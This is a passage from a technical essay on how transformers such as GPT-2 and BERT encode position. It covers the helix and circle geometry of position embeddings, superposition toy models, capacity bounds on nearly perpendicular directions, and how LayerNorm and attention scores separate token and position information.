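| BERT base uncased | 768 | 25% | 8 | 185 |
| BERT large uncased | 1,024 | 23% | 10 | 238 |
| Fixed sinusoids | 128 | 28% | 10 | – |

Three directions hold 90 per cent of the position variance in GPT-2 small but only about a quarter in BERT, so a three-dimensional helix would describe BERT's position embeddings poorly. BERT's learned embeddings need almost as many directions as the fixed sinusoids to hold half their variance, so they are compact mainly in comparison with the token embeddings.

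The leading directions come in pairs that behave like a sine and a cosine, so each pair traces a circle. In ALBERT base v2, ten directions hold almost all the variance, and the main frequencies are 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. The low frequencies give a rough location and the high ones distinguish nearby positions. Wennberg and Henter note that 512 is 2⁹ and suggest that the roughly ten directions may work somewhat like binary digits. That idea doesn't fit the measurements very well, because each frequency is three to five times the one before, not double, and in BERT, which also has 512 positions, the top ten directions hold only 53 to 65 per cent of the variance.

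The first and last positions are outliers in ALBERT too, for a reason that doesn't apply to GPT-2. Every input starts with a special token, CLS, which appears nowhere else. Only the sum of its embedding and the first position embedding matters, so the position embedding doesn't need to lie on the circle. Wennberg and Henter make the same argument about the last position, which always holds the separator token SEP. The argument is weaker for SEP because it also appears in the middle of inputs with two segments, so changing its embedding would change the sums at those positions too.

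Among models that predict the next token, the pattern is much less consistent. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, plotted the cosine similarity of position embeddings against the distance between positions. A helix makes this plot periodic, because similarity falls as two positions move to opposite sides of the circle and rises as they return to the same side. Every size of GPT-2 has this periodicity. In Meta's OPT family, the 350-million-parameter model has it, but the 125-million model and those from 1.3 to 6.7 billion do not. Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific text, has it at 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but at 6.7 billion the similarity is closer to a simple decline with distance.

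Size alone cannot explain this, since both the smallest OPT model and the larger ones lack the pattern. Training data also matters. CodeParrot uses GPT-2's design but learned from Python code, and its 110-million-parameter version has a different periodic pattern from GPT-2 small. Luo and Love also found that in versions of GPT-2 small trained on neuroscience articles, similarity declined weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, became negative and then returned to zero.

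A plot without visible periodicity can still come from sinusoids, because any smooth decline with distance is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The plot oscillates clearly only when one frequency is much stronger than the rest. The larger OPT models may therefore differ from GPT-2 mainly in how evenly they spread the variance over frequencies.

### Why the curve bends

One explanation starts from what an attention head needs in order to look a fixed distance back. The part of the attention score that depends only on position has the form p(i) A p(j)ᵀ, where the matrix A combines the head's query and key matrices. If the position embeddings lay on a straight line, this would be a linear function of j for any given i. Its highest value would always be at one end of the allowed range, either the first token or the current one. With a circle of radius r, A can be a rotation by k positions,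 and the score becomes

r² cos(ω(i − k − j)),

which is highest at j = i − k for every i. The same matrix works on a helix if it ignores the climb.

A slow circle makes this peak very broad. If a full turn takes 500 positions, the score one position away from the peak is only 0.008 per cent lower. For ALBERT's circle with 49 turns, the drop is about 18 per cent. GPT-2's helix is therefore better suited to favouring a region of the text than to picking out one token. This fits *Positional kernels of attention heads*, which reports that the position preferences of first-layer heads in GPT-2 small depend mostly on distance. Some heads favour nearby tokens, while others have preferences that decay slowly or are almost uniform. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds both a sinusoidal and a linear position preference in GPT-2. The helix's circle could produce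 the first and its climb the second.

These findings show that the geometry suits attention by distance, but not that the need for such attention produced the geometry. OPT models without the periodic pattern still work as language models, so a single dominant frequency isn't essential. Luo and Love's neuroscience models come closer to testing the cause, because some were trained on text in backward or permuted order. Permuting the words makes attending to the adjacent position much less useful, yet Luo and Love report the same weak decline in similarity for all the orders, so natural word order can't be the only cause of that decline.

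Another explanation is that weight decay favours short vectors, and a helix keeps them shorter than a line or a circle does. If there are 1024 positions and neighbours must be at least δ apart, the ends of a straight line centred on the origin are about 511δ from the centre. A circle with the same spacing has a radius of about 163δ, and a helix with ten turns and a small climb needs only about 16δ. A line through the origin has a further disadvantage because positions on the same side of the origin differ only in length, and LayerNorm removes differences in overall length.

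The stable lengths Gibson measured are consistent with this account, but nobody has tested it by changing the penalty on length and checking the curve. The account also doesn't explain the low rank, because 1,024 random vectors of equal length would be short and well separated while using all 768 dimensions.

Smoothness explains the low rank better. Suppose the dot product of two position embeddings depends only on the distance between them, so that P[i] · P[j] = f(i − j). Apart from effects at the ends of the sequence, the principal components are then sines and cosines of position, and the Fourier transform of f gives the variance at each frequency. If f changes slowly with distance, only a few low frequencies have much variance, and each contributes a sine and a cosine with equal variance. This accounts for the small subspace and the pairs in BERT and ALBERT.

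*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) develops this mathematics for words with a natural order or layout, such as years and US states. It derives sinusoidal components from the assumption that word statistics depend only on the separation between items, and finds that these predictions agree well with word embeddings and the internal vectors of language models. Those tests support the mathematics, but they don't cover position embeddings or explain why f would be smooth for positions in a text.

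Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, proposes that the geometry comes from which words tend to occur at each position. If μ_i(v) is the probability of word v at position i, the squared Hellinger distance between two positions is

d_H(i, j)² = Σ_v (√μ_i(v) − √μ_j(v))².

On this account, an ideal table would place the position embeddings at these distances from one another. If the distances depend only on how far apart the positions are, the embeddings are approximately sinusoidal.

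Cirrincione compared the prediction with BERT's pretrained position embeddings, using word statistics from SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews. The correlation between the predicted and actual distances was 0.168, so the word statistics account for only about 3 per cent of the variation. This is a weak test, because BERT learned its embeddings from different text. GPT-style models pose another problem for the theory. They usually train on windows cut from long documents, so the mix of words at position 300 is almost the same as at position 600, and the theory would predict very little structure there.

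A simpler check by Cirrincione did find that closer positions tend to have closer embeddings. It compared the embedding of one position with those of two others, one nearer and one farther away. In pretrained BERT, the nearer position had the more distant embedding in 25.4 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for random vectors. In a BERT model trained from scratch for three passes through SST-2, the figure was 48.2 per cent. The smooth arrangement therefore develops during training and takes more than a short run to appear, but the experiment doesn't identify what causes it.

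### Why position uses so few coordinates

The top singular directions of GPT-2 small's position embeddings also have most of their weight on about 40 of the 768 coordinates. A small subspace doesn't have to line up with the coordinates this way. Token embeddings still vary on these coordinates, but less than on the others. Reordering the coordinates would therefore make GPT-2's input look roughly like a long token vector concatenated with a short position vector.

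The network doesn't need to concentrate position in a few coordinates to compute its function. Rotating the residual stream and its matrices together would spread position over all 768 coordinates and change the predictions only slightly, because LayerNorm depends a little on individual coordinates. The cause more likely lies in training, and the leading candidate is Adam, the algorithm most developers use to adjust a transformer's weights.

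The choice of coordinates affects what Adam learns. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates only rotates the step. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so its first step changes every weight that has a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. If that amount is one unit, a gradient of (5, 0) produces a step of one unit along the first coordinate. Rotating the coordinates by 45° turns the gradient into about (3.5, 3.5), and Adam then moves one unit along both coordinates, a step 1.41 times as long.

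*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looks for the cause of a related pattern, in which a few coordinates of the residual stream take extremely large values. It measures this pattern with kurtosis, the average fourth power of a vector's entries divided by the square of their average square. Kurtosis is 3 for entries that follow a bell curve and much higher when a few entries dominate. In a 200-million-parameter model it was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought it down to 3.

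Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. The large values remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which counted against limited numerical precision as the cause. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation wherever a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream stayed close to 3. When every layer used the same rotation, the large values reappeared in the coordinates inside the layers. Adam was the most likely remaining cause, though they did not claim to have proved it.

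In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which treats all rotations alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose past 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Adam needed about one-sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus don't know how Adam's updates lead to the alignment.

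Both experiments measured the residual stream, not the position table P, but the same test could be applied to P. A vector with normally distributed entries on 40 coordinates and zeros on the other 728 has a kurtosis of about 58, so the concentration would be easy to detect. Retraining a small GPT-2 with gradient descent instead of Adam would show whether it disappears. Until someone does this, Adam is a plausible but unproven explanation for GPT-2's position coordinates.

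LayerNorm could also contribute in GPT-2, even though it did not cause the large values in the 2023 experiments. Its learned weights can strengthen or weaken position relative to the token only if the two are mostly encoded in different coordinates. GPT-2 small's first LayerNorm has smaller weights on the position coordinates. Adam's bias toward coordinate axes, by contrast, would not explain why tokens vary less on those coordinates.

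## How much a small model dimension can hold

### A transformer with a coordinate for everything

GPT-2 small uses a small part of its 768-dimensional residual stream for positional information, which leaves most of the space for token information. In a narrower model, the two have to share more of the space. The simplest case to start with is a model in which they don't overlap at all.

*I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a one-layer, GPT-2-style transformer with every weight chosen by hand to continue the pattern aabaabaab. In this pattern, b follows two a's, and a follows one a and one b in either order. The model has two tokens, five positions and a model dimension of 8.

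The first five coordinates mark the position, the next two mark the token, and the eighth is zero. Token b at the third position therefore enters the first layer as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

The attention head reads the position and token coordinates separately. Its keys copy the position coordinates. Its queries contain 1,024 at the current and previous positions, so those two positions get equal high scores and all others get zero. The softmax then gives each of the two a weight of ½. The values depend only on the token coordinates and are 1 for a and −1 for b. The weighted sum is 1 after two a's and 0 after one of each. The output matrix converts a 1 into a large score for b and a 0 into a large score for a.

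Seven dimensions are enough for this design, although the author calls eight "exactly the size required", counting five coordinates for position, two for the token and one for scratch space. The eighth coordinate of the residual stream stays at zero throughout. The head puts its 1 or −1 in the eighth entry of its value vector, which is separate from the residual stream, and the output matrix writes the result to the two token coordinates. Any other entry of the value vector would work as well, because the others are all empty.

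A different design needs only three dimensions. One holds the token, as 1 for a and −1 for b, and the other two hold the five positions, spaced 72° apart on a circle. The head forms its query by rotating the current position vector back by half a step, which puts the query 36° from both the current and previous positions and at least 108° from every other. If the head multiplies the query by a large enough number, the softmax again gives the current and previous positions weights of ½ each.

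Giving every token and every position its own dimension would require 51,281 dimensions in GPT-2 small, about 67 times as many as it has.

### Positions on a circle

A circle holds any number of positions in two dimensions, but they get closer together as their number grows. If T positions are evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, neighbours are separated by an angle of 2π/T, and the straight-line distance between them is

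2r · sin(π/T).

If positions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius r, neighbours are 0.62r apart with 10 positions and 0.006r apart with 1,000. Suppose other components add random noise to the stream, and a later component reads the position by picking the nearest position's point. For an error rate of about 5 per cent, the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the neighbours can be at most 0.16r with 10 positions and 0.0016r with 1,000.

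An attention head also needs larger weights to tell close positions apart. In the three-dimensional version of the aab model, the score gap between the two wanted positions and the next nearest one is proportional to cos(π/T) − cos(3π/T). This difference is 1.12 for 5 positions, 0.36 for 10 and 0.00004 for 1,000. To attend as sharply with 1,000 positions as with 10, the head has to scale its scores up about 9,000 times more, which amplifies any noise in the position vectors by the same factor.

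A second circle that turns faster restores much of the lost distance because it separates neighbours, as the high frequencies do in ALBERT's position embeddings. With 1,000 positions, and with the circles sized so that the whole position vector keeps length r, the smallest distance between any two positions is:

| Layout | Dimensions | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| One circle with 1 turn | 2 | 0.006r |
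| Two circles with 1 and 32 turns | 4 | 0.14r |
| Three circles with 1, 10 and 100 turns | 6 | 0.36r |
| A coordinate for each position | 1,000 | 1.41r |

The three circles work like the hundreds, tens and units digits of a decimal number. Together they use only six dimensions, yet they give a quarter of the distance that 1,000 separate coordinates would.

Position is easy to compress like this because it has an order, so mistaking position 500 for 501 usually does little harm. Tokens have no such order. Placing 50,257 tokens on a circle would put each one next to two others that it might be confused with when there is noise, and no two-dimensional arrangement could put every token only near tokens of similar meaning.

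### Superposition in a toy model

Neural networks can also fit more items than dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

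h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. The transpose of W reads the features back. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x′, weighted by feature importance.

With two features and one dimension, W = (1, −1) stores one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. The input (1, 0) gives h = 1, and reading it back gives (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). The input (0, 1) works the same way with the signs reversed. But the input (1, 1) gives h = 0, which reads back as (0, 0), so both features are lost.

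This arrangement is worthwhile only if the two features are rarely active together, which is why sparsity matters. If each feature is zero half the time, both are active in 25 per cent of inputs, but if each is zero 80 per cent of the time, both are active in only 4 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of different importance with m = 2. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions, like the pair in the example. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

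When feature vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative readings for the others, and a negative bias b removes the small positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading, so the network lengthens the vectors to compensate.

A purely linear network can't do this. Elhage and colleagues write its loss, for a slightly simplified case, as

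Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the interference, and it grows with any overlap, positive or negative. In this linear case, storing more than m features never reduces the total. ReLU changes the result because it makes negative overlaps free whenever only one feature is active.

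The change from dedicated to shared directions is often abrupt. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. The average number of dimensions per stored feature tended to stay at 1 or ½ over a range of sparsities instead of falling smoothly. At ½, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

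Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, kept the features fixed and varied the width m instead. They used 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. At small widths the features split into two groups, one with vectors of normal length and one with vectors close to zero, even though nothing distinguished the features in advance. Above a critical width every feature got a vector. If E is the average number of active features, the critical width grows as

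E · log(n/E),

up to a constant factor. It therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. Below the critical width, extra dimensions reduced the error only slowly. Above it, doubling the width roughly halved the error.

When some features occur more often than others, the frequent ones are more likely to get a vector. Guo and colleagues found that uneven frequencies raise the critical width but lower the error, because the features left out are the rare ones. Word frequencies are very uneven, so a language model that is too narrow might lose separate vectors for its rarest tokens first. Positions should be less at risk, because in training windows of 1,024 tokens each position accounts for about 0.1 per cent of inputs, nearly 50 times the share of an average token in GPT-2's vocabulary. But these predictions come from the toy model, and an exact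 position may be less useful to a language model than a rare word.

### Exactly one token and one position

The input to GPT-2 is much more regular than the toy model's because each sum contains exactly one token and one position. If the 51,281 items were independent features with an average of two active, exactly two would be active in only 27 per cent of inputs, none in 14 per cent, and three or more in 32 per cent.

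A token is also either present or absent, whereas toy features vary in strength, so thresholds are more useful for tokens. In the pentagon, the negative bias distorts weak features because it subtracts the same amount from a feature at 0.5 as from one at 1. Token features avoid this distortion because their only nonzero value is 1.

With these two restrictions, the toy model could in principle reconstruct GPT-2's inputs perfectly in four dimensions, with the tokens on a circle in one plane and the positions on a circle in a separate plane. If n items lie on a circle of radius w and each has a bias of −w² cos(2π/n), then before the ReLU the active item has the value w²(1 − cos(2π/n)), its neighbours are zero, and all others are negative. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect if w is chosen to make the active item's value 1.

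Keeping neighbours on the circle 1.41 apart, the same distance as two one-hot codes, requires longer vectors as the number of items grows. The length w is about 2.3 for 10 items, 225 for 1,000, and 11,300 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. In a real transformer, LayerNorm prevents this growth by rescaling every vector to about the same length, which pushes the neighbours back together. The number of items therefore doesn't determine a minimum dimension by itself. The practical limit depends on noise, rounding and the size of the weights.

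The fact that tokens never occur together also affects which directions should overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on some sets of features that were never active together and others that were always active together. Features that never occurred together tended to share space, preferably in opposite directions. Features that occurred together got perpendicular directions when there was room.

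Each input sum contains exactly one token embedding and one position embedding. The toy results therefore suggest that token embeddings can overlap with each other, and so can position embeddings, but the two groups should stay apart. GPT-2's position embeddings do lie mostly in directions that its token embeddings use little. The match is imperfect evidence, because a particular token and a particular position are close to independent, whereas the toy features that got perpendicular directions were strongly correlated. GPT-2 was also trained to predict the next token, not to reconstruct its input as the toy model was.

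### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

Another way to measure capacity is to ask how many directions fit into d dimensions if no two of them may overlap by more than ε. Overlap here means the absolute cosine. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result in geometry, implies that k directions fit whenever

d ≥ C · ln k / ε²,

where C is a constant that depends on the proof. Turned around, at least exp(dε²/C) directions fit, so the number grows exponentially with d.

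Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, looked for a formula that describes carefully arranged directions better. He started with k random vectors and used the Adam optimizer to push apart the pairs with the largest overlaps. Repeating this for 2,000 to 32,000 vectors and for dimensions from 32 to 4,096 gave results that closely follow

ε = √(1.293 · ln(k/d) / d).

This fit has an average error of 7.9 per cent, compared with about 975 per cent for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula refitted to the same data. The main difference is that this fit uses ln(k/d) instead of ln k. That makes sense when k equals d, because d vectors in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, and ln(1) is zero.

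No arrangement can avoid overlap completely once k exceeds d. The Welch bound, which Guo and colleagues use in their theory, says that the average squared overlap is at least (k − d)/(d(k − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of that. For 2,000 directions, the values are:

| Dimension | Random directions, typical largest overlap | Guha's fit | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|
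| 32 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 768 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

These overlaps determine how well a simple reader can work. Suppose a token vector and a position vector both have length 1, and the reader takes the dot product of their sum with every direction. At d = 32, an overlap of 0.41 could reduce the correct token's dot product to 0.59, while a wrong direction that overlaps with both vectors could reach 0.82. At d = 128, these values are 0.83 and 0.33, so the correct token always scores higher. This is guaranteed when the overlap is below 1/3, which is also the condition that guarantees sparse recovery for two active vectors. By Guha's formula, 2,000 directions reach this limit at about 45 dimensions. Extending the formula to GPT-2's 51,281 rows, well beyond the range he tested, gives about 76 dimensions. Random directions would need about 325.

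Trained embeddings don't follow this ideal arrangement, because related words and neighbouring positions need similar vectors. The formula describes what geometry allows, and Guha presents his capacity figures as upper bounds on what a model could use.

His estimates for real models are much less certain than the formula. They require a value of ε for each model, and he uses the average cosine between token embeddings plus two standard deviations, which he calls a heuristic. For Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096, ε is 0.0645. A version of the formula with four fitted constants then gives a capacity of 40 million directions. The one-constant version above, which fits the test data almost as well, gives about 2.2 billion. Both estimates are extrapolations far beyond the 32,000 vectors in the largest test, and small changes in ε have an exponential effect on them.

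The same threshold causes a problem in Guha's comparison of trained models with chance. He concludes that training has packed the embeddings much more tightly than chance would, because the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula, with the best-fitting constant for random vectors, allows only 277 directions at ε = 0.0645, while Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens. But the lemma limits the overlap of every pair, whereas a threshold of two standard deviations leaves perhaps 2 per cent of pairs above it, or more than 10 million pairs in this vocabulary. By Guha's own measure, the trained tokens overlap more than random ones, since a random table of the same size would have a threshold of only about 0.03.

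Another limitation concerns models with tied embeddings, which use the same matrix to look up tokens and to score the next one, as GPT-2 does. Of the 45 models Guha lists, 14 have thresholds above 0.2, and nearly all of those 14 have tied embeddings. He treats their capacity as impossible to determine, because an average cosine well above zero suggests that the tokens are not close to perpendicular. That may be too pessimistic, because he measures cosines without subtracting the average embedding. If the average embedding were as long as the parts that distinguish the tokens, two tokens with perpendicular distinguishing parts would still have a cosine of 0.5.

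The list does not include GPT-2 or BERT. Most of the listed models use RoPE, so their token embeddings do not have to share the residual stream with position embeddings. The formula can still show how much overlap a small d forces on any set of directions, but Guha's measurements are weak evidence of how GPT-2 divides its space between token and position information.

### A sorting task with 2 to 128 dimensions

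In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of model dimension in a transformer that adds learned position embeddings. They trained 475 small networks to sort random orderings of the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8 by swapping neighbouring items. The networks received the numbers only as tokens, with no information about their values. They had to learn the order from a reward of 1 for the step that finished sorting the list and a small penalty for each step that did not.

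Each network had a single attention head, and the model dimension ranged from 2 to 128. Bhalla and colleagues counted a choice as accurate if it was a correct swap, and checked every possible starting order.

| | Lists of 6 | Lists of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible orders | 720 | 40,320 |
| Networks with perfect accuracy when d > 16 | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| Pairs in the right order in the attention scores, for large d | 87% | 78% |
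| Swaps at the largest gap in the scores | 76.2% | 76.8% |

For lists of six, average accuracy levelled off near 100 per cent at a dimension of about 6 in the longest training runs. The other two measures levelled off at larger dimensions. They test an account of how the networks sort, in which the attention scores from the last position rank all the numbers in the list and the network then swaps the neighbours with the largest difference in score. At small dimensions, the scores ranked close to 50 per cent of pairs correctly, the rate expected by chance. The ranking improved until the dimension reached about 30, then levelled off. The figures for lists of eight cover only networks with near-perfect accuracy. Networks that failed to learn that task well ranked only 57 per cent of pairs correctly.

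Judged by accuracy alone, the useful dimension would therefore seem much smaller than it does when judged by the internal ranking. Networks with few dimensions often swapped the most obviously wrong pair without representing the order of the whole list, which Bhalla and colleagues call a local greedy trap.

Having more room for token and position information can't fully explain the improvement up to 30 dimensions. A list of six uses six token embeddings and six position embeddings, and 12 dimensions are enough to make all twelve vectors perpendicular. For lists of eight, 16 dimensions are enough. Any gain beyond that must have another cause. Wider networks may simply be easier to train, for instance because their random starting vectors overlap less. The typical cosine between two random vectors falls from 0.29 at d = 12 to 0.18 at d = 30.

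Below 12 dimensions, lack of room could matter, but the study doesn't test this directly by reporting how accurately token or position can be recovered from the input sum. The ranking measure also assumes one sorting method, so a low score could mean that a narrow network sorts differently. And the head's queries and keys always had as many coordinates as the residual stream, so the space for storing information and the width of the head that read it changed together.

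### Storing and reading

A narrow transformer can fail in two ways. The input sum may not contain enough information to tell two tokens or positions apart, or the information may be there but an attention head may be too narrow to use it.

Suppose the residual stream represents ten positions as distinct points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. If a head's queries and keys have only one coordinate, each score is the product of two numbers, so the highest score always goes to the largest or smallest key. Without a causal mask, such a head can pick out only two of the ten positions, whatever its weights. A head with two coordinates can pick out any of them. If two positions had identical vectors, no head of any width could distinguish them.

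Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, similarly distinguish representing features from reading them. Suppose at most k of m features are active in each input. If any recovery method is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store all the features as directions in the stream and recover them. If each feature must be recovered with a single dot product, up to a fixed error, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the required number of dimensions grows but don't give a usable minimum.

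The sum of one token and one position has only k = 2 active features, so the two formulas differ by about a factor of two. Reading features only with dot products therefore adds little to the dimension needed at the input. The gap grows quickly with the number of active features and exceeds a factor of 20 at k = 20.

Garg and colleagues also show that storage directions can overlap heavily, as long as each reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage directions. The cosines between token and position embeddings can therefore be large even when trained reading weights would separate the two parts well.

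Attention needs more than the ability to read individual features, because a score depends on a pair of vectors. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how wide the queries and keys must be for one layer to learn a given set of relations, such as which item each other item should attend to. He adds up the key widths of all the heads in the layer. For R relations between items whose embeddings have d dimensions, the total key width has to grow roughly as

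R / d,

up to logarithmic factors. A smaller model dimension therefore requires wider keys. The embeddings overlap more, and every relation a head stores adds interference to the others.

Shrinking a standard transformer makes this requirement harder to meet. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads with 64 key coordinates each, for a total of 768, which equals d. A model with half the dimension usually also has half the total key width. By Adler's formula, the number of relations a layer can store is proportional to the product of these two widths, so the smaller model can store only about a quarter as many.

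Adler finds that several small heads can store more relations than one wide head with the same total width, even when every item attends to only one other. Each small head handles fewer relations, so fewer of them interfere. In his experiments, accuracy rises sharply near the predicted key width, and several heads still outperform one in a one-layer transformer that uses frozen GPT-2 token embeddings.

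A head that reads only the position circle can follow the rule "attend to the previous token" with two key coordinates, provided the noise is low enough. Adler's estimate gives a far larger figure. His model leaves out position, but he suggests treating every token–position pair as a separate item. In GPT-2, there are 50,257 possible tokens at each of two neighbouring positions, and 1,023 such pairs of positions, which makes about 2.6 trillion relations. Dividing by 768 gives a total key width of more than 3 billion. The estimate is larger because it has to cover arbitrary relations, while this rule repeats one relation for every token and every position. An additive input lets a head follow such rules with few key coordinates because the head can ignore the token part.

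An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of failure by varying the key width with d fixed, then varying d with the key width fixed. If a decoder given both embedding tables can identify the token and position from the noisy stream, but the attention head makes mistakes that disappear with wider keys, the key width is the limit. If the decoder confuses the same tokens or positions as the head, wider keys won't help, and the model needs more dimensions, better-spaced embeddings or less noise.

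## How the first layer reads token and position from the sum

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to E[t] + P[i] before the first attention layer. LayerNorm divides the sum by a number that depends on both the token and position embeddings, so the strength of the position signal varies with the token.

### One divisor for both parts

Only the division in LayerNorm mixes token and position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* folds the subtraction of the mean and the learned weights, or gains, into the query and key matrices of GPT-2 small's first layer, and folds the learned offsets into the biases. The result is mathematically equivalent to the original layer, and only the division remains:

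LN(E[t] + P[i]) = E[t]/σ + P[i]/σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the entries of the sum, and

σ² = Var(E[t]) + Var(P[i]) + 2 Cov(E[t], P[i]),

where the variances and the covariance run over the 768 coordinates. A token with a large embedding therefore shrinks the position part.

After the first 100 positions, GPT-2 small's position embeddings have a length of about 3.35. The table shows one of them added to a short token embedding and to a long one, with the two vectors at right angles in both cases.

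| | Short token embedding | Long token embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the token embedding | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Length of the sum | 4.18 | 4.84 |
| σ | 0.151 | 0.175 |
| Position part, as a fraction of the sum's length | 0.80 | 0.69 |

These two cases span the range of σ observed in the first layer, 0.15 to 0.175. Replacing the short token with the long one weakens the position part by 14 per cent. At a given position, the length of the sum stays within about 15 per cent of its average over tokens. Rare tokens tend to have larger embeddings (the rank correlation between token frequency and embedding variance is −0.63), so the position signal is usually a little weaker at a rare token than at a common one.

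Moving a word to another position hardly changes σ because, as Gibson found, the lengths are stable and the cosines are small. The average absolute covariance is 1/46 of the average variance of a token embedding.

If σ varies so little, a constant might work as well. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) tested this throughout the network, replacing σ with averages from 16 prompts while training continued. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended the method to GPT-2 XL. Both projects let the other weights adapt, so they show that a GPT-2 model can work without the coupling, but not that the original model makes no use of it.

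A small transformer trained on walks across a grid gives more direct evidence, because it still had its LayerNorm. For each source token, an attention head in its first layer writes a vector that is almost exactly a constant plus a token vector plus a position vector. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports that the interaction between token and position accounts for less than 0.002 per cent of the variance. The interaction is probably larger in a model with 50,257 tokens of varying length.

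### Four terms in every score

Leave out σ and the biases for now, and let A be a head's query matrix multiplied by the transpose of its key matrix. When token t at position i attends to token u at position j, the score is

s = (E[t] + P[i]) A (E[u] + P[j])ᵀ / 8,

where 8 is the square root of the head's 64 key coordinates. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms.

| Term | Formula, before dividing by 8 | A preference it could express |
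|---|---|---|
| Token–token | E[t] A E[u]ᵀ | "Obama" attends to "Barack" |
| Token–position | E[t] A P[j]ᵀ | A full stop attends to early positions |
| Position–token | P[i] A E[u]ᵀ | Late positions attend to names |
| Position–position | P[i] A P[j]ᵀ | Each position attends to the one before it |

For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates and A has rows (2, 1) and (0.5, 3). The destination (the position doing the attending) has token part (1, 0) and position part (0, 2), and the source has token part (−1, 0) and position part (0, 1). The four terms, in the order of the table, are −2, 1, −1 and 6, which sum to 4. Multiplying the complete vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 1) through A also gives 4.

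The token and position parts in this example are perpendicular, but neither cross term is zero because entries of A connect the first coordinate to the second. With near-orthogonal embeddings, a head can compare tokens without position affecting the result, but whether it does depends on its learned weights.

A head also adds one constant vector to all its queries and another to all its keys, and these biases add further terms to the scores. The key bias changes every score from a given destination by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it. The query bias does affect the attention weights, because its dot product with a key includes one term that depends only on the source token and another that depends only on the source position.

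*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* removed each of the six terms from the scores in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing the two cross terms had the least effect. In GPT-2's first layer, a score is therefore close to the sum of one part that depends only on tokens and another that depends only on positions.

The cross terms can matter a great deal in some models, though researchers working on others sometimes regard them as noise. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small models to match ten-pixel images with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19". In a version with one layer and no LayerNorm or MLP, one head of the image encoder attended to whichever object was on the right. That head's token–position term rose steadily from left to right across the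 image. Removing the term from the model's attention reduced its accuracy at telling left from right to about 50 per cent, which is chance.

This result is less of an exception than it seems. The encoder reads its answer from a class token that is always at the first position, so the class token's embedding and the first position embedding always occur together and affect the model's output only through their sum. The split of a score between the token–position and position–position terms is therefore partly arbitrary. The experiment still shows that the model needs attention that rises from left to right.

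### A position factor and a content factor

For a fixed destination, the terms fall into two groups. One group depends on where the source stands and the other on which token it is:

a(j) = (E[t] + P[i]) A P[j]ᵀ / 8

c(u) = (E[t] + P[i]) A E[u]ᵀ / 8.

The two query-bias terms join these groups in the same way. The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product:

exp(s) = exp(a(j)) · exp(c(u)) = p_j · f_u.

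The attention weight on position j is p_j f_u divided by the sum of these products over all permitted sources. The cross terms fit this product form because, for a fixed destination, each depends on either the source's token or its position, but not both.

An example with three sources shows how the factors combine.

| Source | Position factor | Content factor | Product | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
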